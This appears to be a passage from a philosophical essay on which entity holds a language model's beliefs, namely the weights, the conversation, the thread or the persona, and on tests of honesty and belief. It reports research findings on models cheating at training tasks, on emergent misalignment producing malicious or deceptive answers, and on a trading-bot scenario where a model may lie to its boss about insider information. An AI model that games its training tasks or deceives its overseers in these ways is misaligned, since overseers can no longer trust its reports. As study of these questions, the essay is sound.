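A belief is harder to fake when the test is how it affects what the model learns next. Models that learn to cheat at their training tasks can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, and telling them during that training that cheating is acceptable prevents this. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to get the same protection in advance by training models on documents that presented such cheating as acceptable. The models then described it favourably, but they still began to behave badly when they later learned to cheat.

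Jose and Stastny found that synthetic documents could steer later learning predictably when they added a new association, but not when they had to override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad character. This result may not apply to false claims about Kansas or cakes, because approval of cheating is partly a value, whereas Slocum and colleagues tested isolated factual claims. But it shows that a model can express an implanted view consistently without that view guiding how it learns.

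## Which thing believes: the model, the conversation or the character

A chatbot that has just read a fake news story about engineers moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome may say that the tower is in Rome, while the same model answers "Paris" in another conversation. If the model is the believer, it seems to hold both beliefs. If each conversation has its own believer, neither contradicts itself.

Philosophers call this the individuation problem. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe it as working out which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. They point out that even someone who regards talk of a model's mind as a useful fiction has to face it.

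Whether the model, the conversation or the character holds the belief matters for tests of honesty. The MASK benchmark counts it as a lie when a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gave to neutral prompts, which makes sense if the same believer gave all the answers. If each conversation has its own believer, the benchmark treats a disagreement between two believers as a lie by one of them.

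### The weights and the hardware

Chalmers considers four candidates: the model, the hardware that runs it, the model as it runs in a single conversation, and what he calls a thread. Beckmann and Butlin list his three reasons for rejecting the model. It is an abstract mathematical function, which could exist without anyone running it. It doesn't change during a conversation, although whatever we are talking to seems to learn. It behaves so differently in different contexts that no single description of its character fits.

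The first two reasons seem weaker than the third. We could say the believer is the set of copies a company runs, and a lasting belief needn't change during a conversation. But the third is a serious problem for interpretationists. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in their interpretationist guide to what ChatGPT wants, look for entities whose behaviour we can predict by attributing a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires to them. They agree with Chalmers that a whole model isn't such an entity.

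The hardware is an even worse candidate. A company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may work on many conversations at once. If the chip were the believer, a user could be talking to several believers in one conversation, each of them also talking to other users.

### One running conversation

Goldstein and Lederman attribute beliefs and desires to instances, meaning the model as it runs in a particular conversation. Beckmann and Butlin call this a virtual instance, because it stays the same whichever machines run it. On Goldstein and Lederman's account, an instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also wants whatever its prompt tells it to pursue. We can therefore predict that an instance told to book a trip to the Eiffel Tower will try to do so, using what it has just read about flights.

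Chalmers prefers to treat the believer as a thread, a sequence of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation so far from the one before. He prefers threads because a company can change models in the middle of a conversation, for example by sending a hard question to a model that reasons for longer. If the believer were a virtual instance, the user would then be talking to a new believer, but Chalmers thinks the user is still talking to the same one. He draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have one set of memories for work and another for the rest of their lives.

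Congdon thinks the search for the physical thing we are talking to is interesting but a dead end. That may be true of the choice between one chip and another, but the choice between the model and the conversation affects what counts as a lie.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects both threads and virtual instances. The network runs once for each token, and Birch argues that only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one run to the next. He thinks this is too little to support a lasting mind, and that the partner we seem to be talking to is therefore an illusion.

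Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connection is much richer than the transcript. As a model processes each token, it stores vectors that later runs draw on. In Llama 3 70B, predicting what follows the 101st token draws on 64,000 connections to the previous hundred tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information looks like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a pattern of activity for "rabbit" appeared before the model had begun the new line. It then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", so the transcript contained no trace of the plan until the last word.

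Beckmann and Butlin use the same example against Chalmers. If the company switched models after "His hunger", the new model would reread the transcript and compute its own vectors, and it might finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit". They conclude that a new mind has taken over. When the same model continues on a different server, it usually recomputes almost exactly the same vectors, so they think one mind could survive the move.

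Switching models mid-conversation matters less for beliefs than for plans. A new model that rereads a conversation about someone's Python project will probably pick up most of the same facts. On the instrumental account, we can keep ascribing a belief to the thread as long as the ascription predicts what the thread does.

### The character

Shanahan and two colleagues proposed in 2023 thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, like an actor in improvised theatre. According to the forum post *one reason why we might be especially uncertain about ai*, the model keeps a range of possible characters open and in effect draws one of them at each turn, rather than settling on one at the start.

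In a game of 20 Questions, a chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers yes-no questions about it. If the user asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the same answers. So it may not have had a particular object in mind. By contrast, nearly every character a chatbot is likely to play would say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

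*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* recounts an online debate in which Chalmers argued that Claude "realizes" the ordinary assistant rather than playing it as a role. Jack Lindsey, an AI researcher, asked what the model is doing when it continues a transcript in which John F. Kennedy says he was born in 1917. Saying that the model realizes Kennedy sounds odd, but if it is only playing Kennedy, we need a reason to say that it does more than play the assistant.

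Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that a model can return to in many contexts, and think most roles are shallower. The helpful assistant is one persona, because developers train the model to adopt it by default. Another appeared when Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious or deceptive answers to half of a set of questions, while a version trained on secure code gave none. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it suggests that the training pushed the model into a malicious character it could already play.

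People write to Chalmers about a conscious being that they believe has emerged in their chatbot. He calls this third possible persona Aura. Beckmann and Butlin gave a Qwen model a conversation that had drifted towards such a persona and asked ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. When they shifted the vectors stored from its earlier replies towards the usual assistant, leaving the words unchanged, it called itself a language model all ten times. The experiment is small, but it suggests that the character depends on more than the words in the transcript.

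This gives two more candidates for the believer. One is a persona within a single conversation, so a new mind begins if the assistant turns into Aura. The other is the machinery in a model that produces a particular persona wherever it appears. If a user loses their account and coaxes Aura back in a new conversation, it is natural to say they have found the same Aura again.

However, the two Auras share no memories. If they were a single mind and two users told them conflicting news, that mind would believe both stories. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person whose experiences lead them to believe different things at different times. The comparison isn't entirely convincing, because a person's new belief normally replaces the old one, whereas neither Aura ever learns what the other has heard. Beckmann and Butlin accept that the lack of connection is a significant disadvantage.

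A persona within one conversation has the opposite problem, because it inherits memories formed under another persona. Beckmann and Butlin mention Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but he kept his memories, and we usually count him as the same person. Similarly, a chatbot that learns which Python tools a user has can still use that information after it takes on the Aura persona. This is a good reason to attribute such beliefs to the conversation instead of the character.

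### Playing Darwin

A model playing Charles Darwin may say that light travels through the ether, as physicists of his time believed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model believes such claims or only says them in character. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras, and collected false statements that each character would have believed.

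When a system prompt described the character, the model identified itself as that person every time, but truth probes showed little change in how it represented the statements. The researchers also trained the model in three ways and challenged its false statements with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
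| 300 sample answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer training in the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice, causing emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

On the shift scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because its shift comes from different falsehoods, namely statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse those responsible.

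After training on sample answers, the model didn't give in to every challenge: when challenged on true statements that the character would have accepted, it defended them 65 per cent of the time. It often withdrew a false claim while continuing to speak as the character. This counts against ascribing the belief even to the character, since the simulated Darwin withdraws his claim about the ether as soon as someone mentions experts. After the longer training, the model also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than before, having begun to take on the character's view of the world as well as the voice.

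These results seem to conflict with those of Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a conversation about chakras could reverse a truth direction. This may be because their model had a long conversation that showed it making the false claims, whereas a system prompt only describes a character. The model didn't need to have written the conversation itself, since the effect was about as strong with scripts by other models. When Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the model seemed to criticise its earlier claims, the representation moved part of the way back.

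### Changed belief, role play or lying

When a chatbot says something it denies elsewhere, its belief may have changed, it may be playing a role, or it may be lying. Smith and colleagues discuss a well-known test in which a model plays a trading bot called Alpha. Alpha gets an inside tip, and if it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. If the model says no, it could be lying to the boss, or it could be acting out a scene for a user it doesn't expect to fool.

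Smith and colleagues' experiments on Gemini suggest that the answer depends partly on how believable the prompt is. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen after a system prompt told it so, but dropped the dramatic roles from MASK when told it could stop. The researchers also asked four Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. All but Gemma 3 27B rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users, and all four rated the Qwen prompts far more plausible than the MASK ones. When asked who would write a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher.

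Gemini might have just been obeying its system prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt this, because it readily dropped the role when the prompt told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. But an obedient model might also treat the two prompts differently, since an instruction to pretend implies that the pretence can end. Better evidence comes from what changed Gemini's answer. Convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen sometimes made it identify as Gemini again, as we would expect if it had a belief, but so did contrived prompts resembling attempts to break its safety training. With an empty system prompt, users couldn't easily talk it into saying it was Qwen.

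A chatbot can reasonably believe a system prompt about its identity, because developers often use the prompt to tell it what it is. Someone who wakes up in hospital with amnesia would also believe the name on their wristband.

The three explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose Gemini says it is Qwen, and one of its tasks is to look up its own technical limits.

| Explanation | Told it can stop role-playing | Shown good evidence that it is Gemini | Has to look up its own limits |
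|---|---|---|---|
| Changed belief | Still says it is Qwen | Changes its mind | Consults Qwen's documentation |
| Role play | Says it is Gemini | Says it is Gemini, if the role allows | Depends on whether the task is part of the role |
| Lying | Still says it is Qwen | Tries to explain the evidence away | Consults Gemini's documentation if it thinks nobody will notice |

Questioning alone may not separate a liar from a sincere believer, because both have reason to give the same answers. The task separates them better, but only if we know what the model wants. A liar that cared more about keeping its secret than about getting the limits right would consult Qwen's documentation, just as a sincere believer would.

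A question can also create the state it is meant to detect. Smith and colleagues note that a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic until someone asks. So although Gemini judged, when asked, that a MASK prompt looks artificial, this doesn't prove that it regarded the scene as fiction while it was reassuring the President. The thriller-style description in its reply is better evidence, because nobody had asked about realism yet.

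### Different reasoning, different beliefs

Two conversations about the same facts can end in different conclusions even when the model isn't given a role or a new document. Smolin and Wilder measured this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in each of three domains, they had the model write five separate passages of reasoning, for example about how likely a player was to be a werewolf, without asking it for a number. They then returned to the end of each passage and asked for a probability several times, which produced 750 answers from each model in each domain.

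About half of the variation in the answers about a single case depended on which passage came before. As an invented example, half the passages might lead to answers around 0.3 and half to answers around 0.5, with the answers after any one passage typically varying by about 0.1. The figure leaves out differences between cases, such as one player behaving much more suspiciously than another, so it doesn't mean that half of what a model believes comes from the reasoning it happens to write.

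Smolin and Wilder also repeated their prediction test, inferring the latent belief from answers given after one passage and using it to predict other answers given after the same passage or a different one. The predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the passage was the same, but they usually had some success when it was different.

This supports ascribing beliefs to conversations, because we can't tell what a particular conversation has concluded from the weights and the case alone. It also gives the weights a role, since conversations that reason separately tend to reach similar beliefs. Smolin and Wilder expected the truth to lie somewhere in between. The balance may be different for the strongest models of late 2026, whose reasoning might converge more often.

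The other half of the variation arose even after identical reasoning. It seems better to treat this variation as noise in the answers that express a conversation's belief, or as a sign that the belief was never very precise. If we instead treated every answer as a separate believer, a belief would predict nothing beyond the answer that expressed it. Goldstein and Lederman likewise warn against dividing the system too finely.

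### Whether beliefs can change so easily

Smith and colleagues say that a model's beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals, and some critics conclude that they aren't beliefs at all. We would hesitate to say what a woman believed about the Eiffel Tower if her answer changed with each person who asked.

The obvious reply is that beliefs should change with evidence. An agent that corrects its hotel search after checking a map is a better believer than one that ignores it. Reasoning can also properly change a belief without new evidence, as when a detective reviews the clues and suspects somebody else.

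This reply works for some kinds of instability but not others. A careful reasoner should reach roughly the same conclusion each time from the same evidence, so conclusions that vary widely between passages are a fault, although people have it too. The reply also doesn't account for the truth direction that reversed at each change of speaker in an argument about consciousness, since a change of speaker isn't evidence.

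Whether instability counts against ascribing a belief therefore depends on the proposition and the supposed believer. We can reasonably say that a model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, meaning that conversations run on its weights start with that belief and normally keep it unless the context contradicts it. But the belief that a user manages his Python software with Poetry belongs to one conversation, because the next user may use something else.

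The same distinction helps in interpreting MASK. A model's answers to neutral prompts show what its conversations believe by default. They are also good evidence of what a conversation under pressure believes, unless the prompt gives the model a reason to change its mind as well as a motive to say something else. A plausible statement that the model is Qwen seems to give it such a reason.
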